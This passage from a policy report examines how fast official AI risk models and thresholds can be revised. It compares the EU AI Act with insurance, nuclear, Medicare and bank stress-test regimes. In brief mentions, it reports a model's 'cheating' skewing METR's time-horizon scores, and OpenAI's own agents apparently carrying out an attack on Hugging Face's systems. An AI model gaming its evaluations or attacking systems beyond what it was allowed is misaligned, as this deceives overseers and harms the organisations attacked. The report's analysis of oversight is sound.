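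The Commission can also designate an AI model that the threshold missed, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, without approval from Parliament or the Council. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, but only six months after designation. At the four-month rate, capabilities would double one and a half times during that wait, so an AI model that was close to the frontier at designation might be well behind by then.

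Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced a designation. Enforcement has still begun, and Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk.

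Individual decisions are practical for a few unusual cases. If hundreds of AI models pass the threshold, as Martens expects, the AI Office could face hundreds of rebuttals, each with its own evidence. Reviewing them would take up much of the time the office had saved by not revising the outdated general rule.

### Guidelines, the Code of Practice and the Taskforce

The Commission has moved much faster with non-binding documents. It opened a public consultation on guidelines for general-purpose AI models on 22 April 2025 and published the guidelines in July, less than three months later. The Joint Research Centre's experts had been contributing to them since September 2024, so the whole process took about ten months.

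Under the guidelines, an AI model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's AI model takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. The European Commission (2025) said in its consultation paper that it would update the guidelines as technology changed, which it can do without Parliament or the Council.

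The guidelines are faster to revise but have little legal force. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A developer can therefore challenge a number in the guidelines, and the guidelines can't override a number in the Act, such as the 10²⁵ threshold. A risk model published as guidelines could be up to date, but companies could dispute its results when the stakes were high enough.

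The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which has its own review dates, is voluntary. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or by other means. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that following the Code brings no presumption of conformity, under which a developer counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, bring that presumption.

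Harmonised standards have been the slowest instrument. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The Commission had still not requested any for general-purpose AI models. If a standard for an official risk model also took 41 months, AI capabilities would double about ten times before it appeared, assuming they double every four months.

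The Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office meets companies that have signed the Code, works much faster. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how it interprets two parts of the Code's safety chapter. It said that data on how people use an AI model after its release can count as monitoring and should feed into the assessment of systemic risk. It also said it would accept "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses let a developer release a riskier model because competitors already offer similarly unsafe ones. The AI Office published its report on the meeting 17 days later.

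Using data from real use is like adding an indicator to a risk model, and the AI Office did it without amending the Code. But the rule on marginal risk determines how much danger society should tolerate once one company has lowered its standards. The AI Office's answer was strict, but a meeting between officials and the companies concerned is a poor place to decide this, because the people who would be harmed are not part of it and companies that haven't signed the Code don't have to follow the result.

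| Instrument | Time taken so far | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on the 10²⁵ threshold | More than 13 months without a change | Binding on all developers |
| First harmonised standard for high-risk AI | 41 months from request | Presumption of conformity |
| Guidelines on general-purpose AI | Under 3 months from consultation, about 10 with the technical work | Not binding, but the basis for enforcement |
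| Taskforce interpretation of the Code | 17 days from meeting to report | None of its own |

Informal documents also accumulate. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) added a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for just one of the Code's commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. A developer may now have to read the Act, the guidelines, the Code, the Taskforce's reports and a separate study to work out what the AI Office expects. An authority that updated a risk model through documents like these would also need one official version that always showed the current numbers.

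### Monthly numbers in insurance

EU insurance law combines binding rules with numbers that change every month. Solvency II, which has applied since 2016, requires each insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that only one in 200 would be worse. Parliament and the Council set that standard in a directive. The Commission added a delegated regulation whose standard formula prescribes a shock for each kind of risk, such as a sudden fall in share prices. The insurer calculates what it would lose in each shock and combines the losses. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) supplies current market data.

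The directive requires EIOPA to publish interest-rate data at least every quarter, and in practice EIOPA does so every month. The Commission then adopts short legal acts each quarter that make the figures binding. EIOPA also publishes a monthly adjustment to the shock for shares. The basic shock for shares listed in developed countries is a fall of 39%, and the adjustment is

½ × ((current share index − 36-month average) / 36-month average − 8%),

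up to a maximum of ten percentage points in either direction.

If share prices are 10% above their three-year average, the adjustment is plus 1 point and the shock is 40%. An insurer with €100 million in shares must then count a loss of €40 million. If prices are 20% below the average, the formula gives minus 14 points, the cap limits this to minus 10, and the insurer counts a loss of €29 million. The lower requirement makes insurers less likely to sell their shares in a crash, when selling would push prices down further.

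EIOPA can publish these numbers so often because legislators have already settled the formula and the cap, leaving it almost no discretion. This also fits EU law, because the Court of Justice has held since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958 that EU institutions can't give wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so this limit does not apply to it in the same way, but a separate EU agency for AI would face it.

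Changing the formula is much slower. In February 2019 the Commission asked EIOPA for advice on a general review, and in September 2021 it proposed a new directive. Parliament and the Council adopted the directive in November 2024, and it applies from 30 January 2027, nearly eight years after the request. Among other changes, it widens the cap on the share adjustment from 10 to 13 percentage points.

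Fresh data can also hide an outdated formula. The standard formula in the delegated regulation applied no downward shock to negative interest rates, on the assumption that they would not fall any further. When they did, EIOPA's monthly data recorded the change, but the formula stayed the same. EIOPA advised the Commission in February 2018 to correct this. The Commission left the correction out of its 2019 amendment and postponed it to the general review, whose changes apply from 2027. For years, insurers put accurate new data into a calculation that understated one of their main risks. The correction would have required many life insurers to hold more capital, so the case also supports the suspicion that authorities are slower to make changes that increase the burden on companies.

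### Which AI risk numbers could an authority publish monthly?

An AI authority could publish benchmark scores every month, as long as it obtained them under the official test protocol and the mapping converted them into success chances automatically. It could do the same with the cost of running AI models, the number of recorded attacks and the average loss per attack. Testing takes about two weeks, so with monthly publication the data would never be more than about six weeks old. In six weeks, AI capabilities would go through about half a doubling at the 89-day rate. In the invented example, with a slope of 1 and a four-month doubling time, the true harm would reach about $9 million before the next update replaced the $3.4 million figure, compared with $85 million under a delegated act.

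Capability scores, however, are much less reliable than share prices. A stock index reflects many trades, whereas an authority may have only one new AI model to test in a month, and METR's time horizons can be wrong by a factor of two. Copying the insurance formula's 36-month average would make the estimate steadier but badly outdated, because the average measurement would be 18 months old. At the four-month doubling rate, capabilities would have doubled four and a half times since then. A cap on monthly changes would also be risky, because it would hold the official estimate down when AI suddenly became more dangerous.

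The mapping isn't suited to monthly publication because changing it requires new expert judgements. If it goes out of date, an AI authority could repeat the interest-rate mistake by publishing current scores every month but converting them into success chances that are much too low. The authority therefore needs a faster legal route than a delegated act for changing the mapping, with published evidence and a short period for objections.

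Some changes that look technical are policy decisions. One test is whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the number. If a new AI model scores higher and the mapping raises 0.119 to 0.15, they could dispute only the measurement. But suppose the experts' range for each step runs from 0.08 to 0.2, and the authority switches from their best guess of 0.119 to the top of the range. The estimated annual harm rises from $3.4 million to $16 million. If the tolerance threshold is $10 million, a company can no longer release its AI model, although the evidence hasn't changed. The authority has become more cautious, and legislators or voters might reasonably want a say in that.

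Scoring rules can mix facts and policy in the same way. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted cheating. How to count cheating is partly a factual question, because an authority can study whether real attackers would benefit from the same tricks. It also depends on how cautious the authority wants to be when the evidence is unclear. Legislators can set that level of caution in advance, for example by requiring the authority to use the value that 90% of experts consider high enough. The authority could then update the value whenever the evidence changed, without making a new political choice.

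The reason for a change matters as much as its size. If the Commission raised the 10²⁵ threshold because new evidence showed that AI models just above it no longer matched the most advanced ones, it would be keeping the legislature's rule up to date. If it raised the threshold by the same amount to spare French and German companies the cost of compliance, as their governments wanted, it would be changing whom the rule protects.

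## What do scheduled reviews achieve, and can they come too often?

The European Commission left its 10²⁵ threshold alone partly because no law set a deadline for it to act. A scheduled review sets one, so someone has to recheck the numbers even if nobody has complained about them. Several AI laws now contain such deadlines, but most of them require only a report. Authorities that run risk models for nuclear plants, health insurance and banks have scheduled reviews for years, but some of their numbers have still become outdated. The banking industry also complained that requirements changed too much from year to year.

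### Review dates in AI law

California's SB 53 has the clearest timetable. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must then recommend whether and how to update them so that they "accurately reflect technological developments". An entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the Legislature as the recipient and gives no end date.

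The department can recommend a new definition but not adopt one. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that any update needs the Legislature's approval, and that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly shows that amendments replaced that power with the annual report, which left only the slower route of legislation. Ordinary California statutes take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest. At the four-month doubling rate, AI capabilities would double three times in that year.

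Under Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, in the 2024 text, the Commission must check "once a year" whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. This annual check does not cover the computation threshold for general-purpose AI models. The Commission must also report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, and propose amendments "if necessary". Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate review of the Code of Practice "as appropriate".

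| What is under review | When | Who reviews it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's definitions | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | California's Department of Technology | The Legislature |
| The AI Act's list of high-risk uses | Yearly | The Commission | The Commission, by delegated act |
| The AI Act's list of banned practices | Yearly | The Commission | Parliament and the Council |
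| The AI Act as a whole | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Commission | Parliament and the Council |

Any of these reviews can end without a change, leaving the old rule in place. Maldonado wants Congress to go further and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a process for updating it regularly. A four-year cycle would be of little use for such a definition, because if capabilities doubled every four months, they would double 12 times between reviews.

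Legal scholars use the term "planned adaptation" for regulation that schedules its own revision. In one of the oldest examples, the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency since 1977 to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, but the agency has often taken longer. It finished reviews of its limits on fine particles and dust in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, six to ten years apart, and it finished the 1997 review under a court order. In 2007, GAO examined how nine agencies reviewed their existing rules and found that reviews required by law most often led to no change, while reviews that agencies chose to carry out led to action more often. That may be because agencies choose to review rules they already suspect are wrong.

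### Reactor models that change every few years

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has its own risk models of the individual plants it oversees. These Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models estimate the chance that a chain of failures will damage a reactor's core. Plant owners have their own calculations, but NRC staff use SPAR to judge how serious an inspection finding is and how strongly to respond to an incident.

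The agency revises the structure and parameters of its models on separate timetables. According to an older NRC poster, there were 77 SPAR models for the 104 plants then operating, and staff updated about 12 models a year to reflect changes at the plants. At that rate, updating all 77 would take more than six years. Replacing a pump or adding a generator changes one plant's structure, so staff can reasonably start with the plants that have changed most.

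The failure rates come from Idaho National Laboratory. According to the laboratory's *What's New in the 2022 Update*, every year its analysts study losses of outside electricity and other events that can start an accident. Since 2016, they have updated their studies of components and safety systems every two years. The numbers in the SPAR models use data up to the end of 2020, and the laboratory planned the next update with data up to 2025. The agency therefore gets new evidence every year or two but adds it to the official calculation only about every five years.

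Five years is a reasonable interval between reviews of a reactor's risk model. A recent Idaho National Laboratory study of emergency power systems uses records from 93 reactors between 1998 and 2024. Another year of operation would add about 4% to that record, and the study's summary reports no statistically significant trend. If an AI authority also waited five years to change its model's parameters, capabilities would double 15 times in that period at the four-month rate.

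The agency's way of organising its models is easier to copy. All SPAR models use the same conventions for naming components and drawing accident sequences, so analysts can apply one set of new failure rates to dozens of plants at once. An AI authority with nine attack scenarios could do the same by defining "gaining entry" identically in each. It could then use new evidence about that step to correct every scenario in which it occurs.

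### Yearly notices in Medicare

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older Americans, has a much faster calendar. Many people receive Medicare benefits from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. CMS pays these insurers more for sicker patients, using a risk score based on each person's age, sex and recorded diagnoses. It publishes proposed changes early each year, takes comments for at least 30 days, announces the final version by the first Monday in April and applies it from the following January.

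This calendar lets CMS revise the model every year but does not guarantee recent data. The version CMS introduced in 2024 used diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019. CMS phased it in, giving it about a third of the weight in 2024, two-thirds in 2025 and full weight in 2026. The previous version used spending data from 2015, so about a third of each score in 2025 was still based on ten-year-old spending data.

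Medicare also has to correct scores that rise for the wrong reasons. An insurer earns more if it records more diagnoses, even when its patients are no sicker. CMS makes two corrections. A normalisation factor keeps the average score in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors directly, at 1.0 as recorded diagnoses change over time. A separate adjustment lowers private insurers' scores because they code more intensively, and since 2018 CMS has set it at the legal minimum of 5.9%. If a patient's raw score is 1.2 and the normalisation factor is 1.05, the final score is

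(1.2 / 1.05) × (1 − 0.059) ≈ 1.08.

The insurer receives about 8% more than for an average patient, instead of 20% more.

An AI risk model would have the opposite problem, because a developer gains from a score that is too low. Medicare can estimate the distortion because it has a comparison group, the patients of doctors who have less to gain from recording extra diagnoses. An AI authority would have to create such a group, for example by having independent testers repeat a sample of the developers' evaluations. A factor that kept the average AI model's score constant would be harmful because it would remove the rise in capability along with the distortion.

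### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests every year whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes the test. Staff write a scenario with 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices, and feed it into 21 component models together with each bank's data. The models project the bank's income, losses and capital over nine quarters. For most loans, they calculate the projected loss by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the loan that the bank would lose and the amount outstanding, much like SaferAI's method multiplies attack steps. The banks supply the data, but the Federal Reserve chooses the equations and numbers so that the results are comparable and do not depend on the banks' own projections.

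Since 2020, the results have also set part of each bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. Capital here means shareholders' money that can absorb losses, measured as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. The buffer is the fall in this ratio during the test plus four quarters of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If a bank's ratio falls from 13% to 10% and its dividends come to 0.4%, its buffer is 3.4%. In the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), Truist has the minimum buffer and a total requirement of 7.0%, while the US arm of UBS has a buffer of 5.2% and a total of 9.7%.

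A yearly test can therefore change a bank's capital requirement every year. For a bank with $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, each percentage point of the requirement is $5 billion that it can't pay out to shareholders. Volkova's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* quotes a statement in which Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complained of "unreasonable year-over-year volatility." In December 2024, the Federal Reserve said it would reform the tests, and banking groups sued it soon afterwards. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that the groups argued the test scenarios should go through public notice and comment, like ordinary rules.

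The Federal Reserve responded with two sets of proposals. In April 2025, it proposed averaging each bank's results over two years and giving banks more time to adjust by moving the date new buffers take effect from 1 October to the following 1 January (Federal Reserve, 2025). In October, it proposed publishing its models and taking public comment on the yearly scenarios and on material changes to the models (summarised in Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). It would publish full documentation by 15 May each year and reply to substantive comments before using a material change. It could still make technical improvements without consultation, as long as the documentation identified them.

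These arrangements make the data older. To leave time for comments on the scenarios, the October proposal moved the test's balance-sheet date from 31 December to 30 September. Under the old calendar, a buffer took effect nine months after the balance-sheet date, but with both proposed changes the gap is 15 months. By the time the next buffer replaces it, the data are 27 months old instead of 21, and half of the averaged result comes from a test one year older.

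### A review without an effect

The consultation also interrupted the yearly updates. The Federal Reserve first asked for comments by 22 January 2026, then extended the deadline to 21 February (RegAlert, *Extension of Comment Period for Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability*, 2025). On 4 February, the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027. Bowman said that waiting would let the Federal Reserve correct any deficiencies the public found in its models. The 2026 test went ahead using the 2025 models, with a few exceptions (Federal Reserve, *2026 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026).

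The 2026 annual review took place on time, but the Federal Reserve had voted in advance not to use its results, so they had no effect on the requirements. Some banks take the test only every other year and were not tested in 2025, so the Federal Reserve based their buffers on results from 2024. The 2024 test used balance sheets from 31 December 2023, which will be at least three years old when the buffers change.

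Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, had predicted something like this in October 2025, when he warned that the test could become "an ossified exercise" and that banks could learn to game it (Barr 2025, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). When the board froze the buffers, he dissented and pointed out that the board's own rules called for new requirements based on the 2026 test. He argued that public comment on the models was already causing the tests "to stagnate" (Barr 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*).

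The freeze is evidence for his view, but it accompanied the first consultation on all 21 models. Later consultations will usually cover fewer changes and may cause less delay. The freeze alone doesn't show whether the old buffers were too low, since a bank's risks could have risen or fallen. Public comment can also improve the test. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that comments and newer data led to several changes in the proposed 2026 scenarios, although the Federal Reserve described the final versions as substantially similar.

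The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the reforms on 30 September 2026. The vote was 6 to 1, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the final rules largely follow the proposals. Averaging starts in 2028 so that the calculation uses only models the public has commented on. Barr voted against the rules because he thought they would leave the test without credibility. The banks got most of what they wanted, and Hill (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*, that they were dropping their lawsuit.

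The reform took 21 months from announcement to final rules. At the four-month rate, AI capabilities would double about five times in that period. The reform also left some work unfinished. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, mentions a further 60-day consultation on how to model non-interest income.

Yearly reviews also updated the data in the Federal Reserve's models on schedule without keeping their structure current, as had happened with negative interest rates in EU insurance. In January 2020, most large and mid-sized US banks adopted an accounting standard that makes them set money aside for losses over the whole life of a loan. In late 2025, the Federal Reserve still had not built the standard into its models. This was partly because its simpler method already looked four quarters ahead and gave similar totals, but the Federal Reserve also said that adopting the standard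 would probably count as a material change and so need public comment.

### What averaging does to noise and to a trend

Averaging is the Federal Reserve's main answer to volatility. It expects the reforms to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, and simple algebra gives the same figure. Let xₜ be a bank's test result in year t. Without averaging, the requirement changes from one year to the next by xₜ − xₜ₋₁. With a two-year average, it changes by

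(xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/2 − (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂)/2 = (xₜ − xₜ₋₂)/2.

If the results vary randomly around a steady level, results two steps apart typically differ by as much as consecutive ones. Averaging each result with the previous one therefore halves the typical change from one value to the next. The average is also a better estimate of the steady level than either result alone.

Averaging works less well if the results follow a trend. Suppose they rise by g every year. Then xₜ − xₜ₋₂ is 2g, and the requirement still rises by g a year, so companies face the same yearly change as before. But the average always lags g/2 behind the latest result. For a bank whose risks drift slowly, g is small and the lag hardly matters.

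AI capabilities have a strong trend, so a two-year average underestimates current harm. In the invented example, with independent steps, a slope of 1 and a four-month doubling time, expected harm rises from $3.4 million to $781 million in a year. The two-year average would be $392 million, half the true figure at the newer measurement. With a slope of 0.4, harm rises 18-fold and the average is again too low by a factor of almost two. Even in the slowest case in the earlier table, where harm grows 1.8-fold in a year, the average is more than a fifth too low.

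The longer the period an average covers, the more outdated results it includes. An authority could average several measurements from the same few weeks, such as repeated runs, results from more than one benchmark, or tests by two independent teams. That would reduce random error without including last year's results. It wouldn't remove a mistake that all the measurements share, like the grading error in Cybench.

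### How much of a change is noise?

Measurement error still limits how much an authority can learn from frequent reviews. METR's time horizons can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If that is roughly a 95% range, the typical error is about half a doubling. The change between two independent measurements then has a typical error of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 doublings. The next table compares this error with the real change in capability between measurements, also in doublings.

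| Time between measurements | Real change, D = 7 months | Real change, D = 4 months | Real change, D = 89 days | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| 3 months | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 6 months | 0.86 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 12 months | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

At the four-month rate, a change measured over one month would be mostly noise, while the real change over three months is about as large as the measurement error. This probably overstates the error, because measurements that use the same tasks share some errors, which cancel out when one measurement is subtracted from the other.

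The authority should still replace the old number with the new one, because the old measurement had its own error and also misses any change since it was made. After one month at the four-month doubling rate, the old number's typical total error is the square root of 0.5² + 0.25², or 0.56 doublings, compared with 0.5 for the new measurement. The new number is slightly better after a month and much better after a year. Frequent revision therefore doesn't make the estimate less accurate, but it does make companies respond to changes that later turn out to be random. This is a good reason to smooth the duties that follow from the estimate, but a weaker reason to measure less often.

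### Planning, lobbying and comparison over time

Companies need to know what rules they will face. A developer may spend months training an AI model, and a revised parameter could push the model's estimated risk above the tolerance threshold just before release. A fixed calendar helps companies plan even when nobody can predict the numbers. Medicare insurers know that the final version comes out by early April, and banks will know to expect the documentation by 15 May. An authority that revised its risk model whenever it liked could be much harder to plan around, even if the average interval between revisions were the same.

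Phase-in gives companies more time, but its effect depends on whether the authority phases in the risk estimate or the duties based on it. If the evidence raised the expected harm from $3.4 million to $39 million and the authority gave the new figure a third of the weight, as CMS did with its new model, the official estimate would be about $15 million, which describes neither the old AI models nor the new ones. The authority could instead publish $39 million at once and phase in the duties, for example by giving developers two months to strengthen their safeguards. The public would then know the current estimate and could see that the delay was a policy choice. For a severe danger, the authority might reasonably allow no delay.

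Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that Barr suggested a bigger separation for banks. To keep the stress tests rigorous, he wanted to stop deriving capital levels directly from the results. Similarly, 鲍 reports that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would use the tests as a flexible way to find weaknesses and make banks correct them. Supervisors could then change the models freely, because no formula would turn the results into billions of dollars of capital. But an AI authority that did this would give up the equal treatment that an official risk model is meant to provide, and each company would have a reason to argue for an exception.

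Every review also gives lobbyists a date to prepare for. In a letter on the 2025 proposals, published by Mondo Visione, banking associations asked for public comment on all changes to the models, even minor ones. The Federal Reserve had already warned that this would limit its ability to revise the models after unforeseen events. Barr complained in February 2026 that the board had made several changes that made the test less severe and had left out others that would have kept it realistic. This is a dissenter's view, but an authority could let outsiders check such a complaint by publishing the effect of each change separately.

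Industry would still apply pressure if reviews were less frequent. An industry that benefits from an old number can lobby against opening a review, and in California it would only have to persuade the Legislature to ignore a report. But companies do not always favour older data. The associations also asked to keep 31 December as the balance sheet date, which would have made the data more recent than under the Federal Reserve's proposal. They may want to avoid the cost of a new reporting date, or to have the test reflect what companies own now.

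The remaining objection is that frequent revisions make results hard to compare, because a rise in the official estimate could come from a more dangerous AI model or from a new parameter. Regulators can separate the two by numbering the versions of their risk model and running the old and new ones in parallel. Suppose version 1 gives $3.4 million for last year's best AI model and $10 million for this year's, while version 2 gives $25 million for this year's. AI progress then accounts for about a threefold rise, and the revision for a further factor of 2.5. METR did something similar when it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 AI models on its new set of tasks.

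Running the old and new versions of a risk model together takes little extra work if only parameters have changed, because both use the same test results. A new benchmark requires more work, since the authority has to test older AI models on it, and some of them may no longer be available. The old version also stops being useful once AI models reach the maximum score on its benchmark. But it needs to run only until enough AI models have been assessed with both to show how the versions differ. During that time, the law should specify which version is binding, or each company will cite the one that gives it the lower risk estimate.

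### Where the older precedents mislead

*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) ranks US federal agencies to find those from which an AI authority could learn. It uses measures such as the share of staff with doctorates, fines against powerful companies, and how often an agency's regulations mention risk assessment and uncertainty. The Federal Reserve and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both ranked in the top 5%. The paper presents the ranking as a way to find case studies, not as an endorsement of the agencies' methods. None of the measures covers how quickly the regulated technology changes, so a high rank is little evidence that an agency's review interval would suit AI.

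Banks and reactors have long records that remain relevant. The Federal Reserve can use past recessions to estimate how unemployment affects mortgage defaults, because people who lose their jobs still struggle to repay their loans. Engineers can learn something about a reactor pump in 2025 from one in 2005. Data on an AI model from two years ago is much less useful for understanding today's best one, and more years of data don't improve an estimate if most of them cover systems that nobody uses any more.

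Outdated numbers also cause different errors in banking and AI. A bank may become riskier or safer while its buffer stays the same, so some of the errors offset each other across many banks. But while AI capabilities are rising, an official risk model's estimated chances of success tend to become too low for all the leading AI models at once, unless defences improve just as fast. At the four-month doubling rate, a one-year freeze like the Federal Reserve's would leave the risk model's capability data at least three doublings out of date.

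## When should the model be changed at once, and by what legal route?

Freezing a risk model for a year does the most damage when something happens that makes its numbers plainly wrong before the next review. An authority therefore needs a legal way to change the model within days or weeks, and a rule for when to use it. US law offers several such routes. EU law has one too, but the AI Act does not include it.

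### Triggers that outsiders can check

Companies and courts will accept an emergency power more readily if the law defines its triggers in advance. Four kinds of event can make an official risk model wrong between reviews.

An indicator's score can rise above the range that the mapping covers. The authority can check for this without using judgement, because it knows the highest score to which its experts attached a value. The trigger should be set a little below that ceiling, because replacing a benchmark takes time. On Cybench, a trigger at 85% would have gone off when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, one version before Opus 4.6 reached 100%.

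Staff check whether the risk model's structure covers an incident by trying to write the incident as a sequence of steps from the existing scenarios. If a step is missing, or the model gives it a probability of zero, the structure is incomplete. A cyberattack with no human attacker fails this check at the first factor, the number of attackers.

A test can prove invalid because of leaked answers, faulty grading or cheating. Every large benchmark contains some errors, so they should trigger an immediate change only above a minimum size. The authority could rescore the results under each defensible scoring rule and change the model at once if the risk estimates differ by more than a factor of two. METR's three conflicting time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have met this threshold.

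Finally, a new AI model can exceed the forecast. At each revision, the authority would publish the capability it expects in the coming months and how far above that level a model must be to require action. If a regulator had set this margin beforehand, it would have known whether to act when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's trend for cyber tasks, even though nobody could yet tell whether progress had permanently sped up.

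Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice already accept similar triggers for their own risk assessments. Under the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must update their report on an AI model if its tools or inference compute change materially, if a similar AI model is involved in a serious incident or near miss, or if new developments undermine their tests. They must also state in advance what would invalidate their reasons for accepting the risk. An authority could likewise publish, for each parameter in its risk model, the observation that would show the number to be wrong.

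### False alarms

Measurement error alone will sometimes set off the forecast trigger. Suppose the typical error is half a doubling, as in the earlier comparison of review intervals, and the authority tests 20 AI models a year, all exactly on forecast. The table gives the chance of at least one false alarm in the year, and the chance of catching an AI model that really is 1.5 doublings ahead.

| Margin above forecast | Tests that must exceed it | At least one false alarm a year | Chance of catching the advanced AI model |
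|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 doublings | One | 97% | 98% |
| 1 doubling | One | 37% | 84% |
| 1.5 doublings | One | 3% | 50% |
| 1 doubling | Two | 1% | 71% |

A margin of half a doubling would produce an alarm almost every year. Requiring a second test at a margin of one doubling nearly eliminates false alarms and still catches seven in ten advanced AI models. During a two-week second test, capabilities would grow by a little over a tenth of a doubling if they double every four months. The second test has to use different tasks, because an error common to both tests would trigger a false alarm in both. Most AI models are well behind the leaders, so false alarms would be rarer than the table suggests.

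How sure the authority should be before it acts depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm that an immediate change would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is worthwhile if qH is greater than (1 − q)C, which means

q > C / (C + H).

In the invented example, suppose an alarm suggests that each step's chance of success has risen from 0.119 to 0.269, and the alternative to acting at once is to wait 5.5 months for a delegated act. If the alarm is real, the extra harm during the wait is about $16 million. If acting on a false alarm would cost developers $4 million in delayed releases, the authority should act when it thinks the chance that the alarm is real is above 20%. This assumes stricter duties would prevent all the extra harm. If they prevented only a quarter of it, the threshold would rise to 50%.

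The same reasoning suggests that changes that lower the risk estimate can usually wait for an ordinary review. Delaying them costs companies money but doesn't leave the public exposed to a danger that the official estimate understates.

### Who may pull the trigger

A numerical trigger can take effect automatically once a second test confirms the score. The other triggers need judgement, and if one authority has sole control over them, it may never use them, much as the Commission left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. The AI Act gives some of this power to outsiders. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes a panel of 60 experts, appointed on 1 June 2026, that can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert.

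To issue an alert under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that an AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. This is a low standard of evidence, but the voting rule is demanding. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel, or 31 votes. The AI Office then has two weeks to open an investigation or close the alert, although the deadline is suspended if it asks for more information. The regulation provides payment for tasks that the AI Office requests, so alerts that members prepare on their own initiative appear to be unpaid.

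A majority vote protects developers from a single alarmed expert, but collecting 31 votes from people with other jobs could take weeks. Only a third of the panel's members need to support a request for a developer's documents. An authority could apply that lower threshold to opening an urgent review of a parameter and still require a majority to change it.

Reports should come from others as well as developers, because developers may not know what has happened. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has opened a complaints tool and a whistleblower tool for suspected breaches of the AI Act. An official risk model would need a similar channel where victims, researchers and staff at AI companies could report errors in the calculation as well as breaches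 of the law.

### The urgency procedure missing from the AI Act

An alert can lead to quick action against one AI model. The European Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the EU AI Act and evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to its source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or to reduce the risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". But neither these measures nor designating the model as a systemic risk changes a threshold or benchmark for the next AI model.

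The Commission needs a delegated act to change those, and the European Commission's *Article 97* has no urgency procedure. The usual three-month objection period therefore applies even in an emergency, unless Parliament and the Council both waive it. The AI Omnibus amended this article in July 2026 to cover two new delegated powers but did not add a faster procedure.

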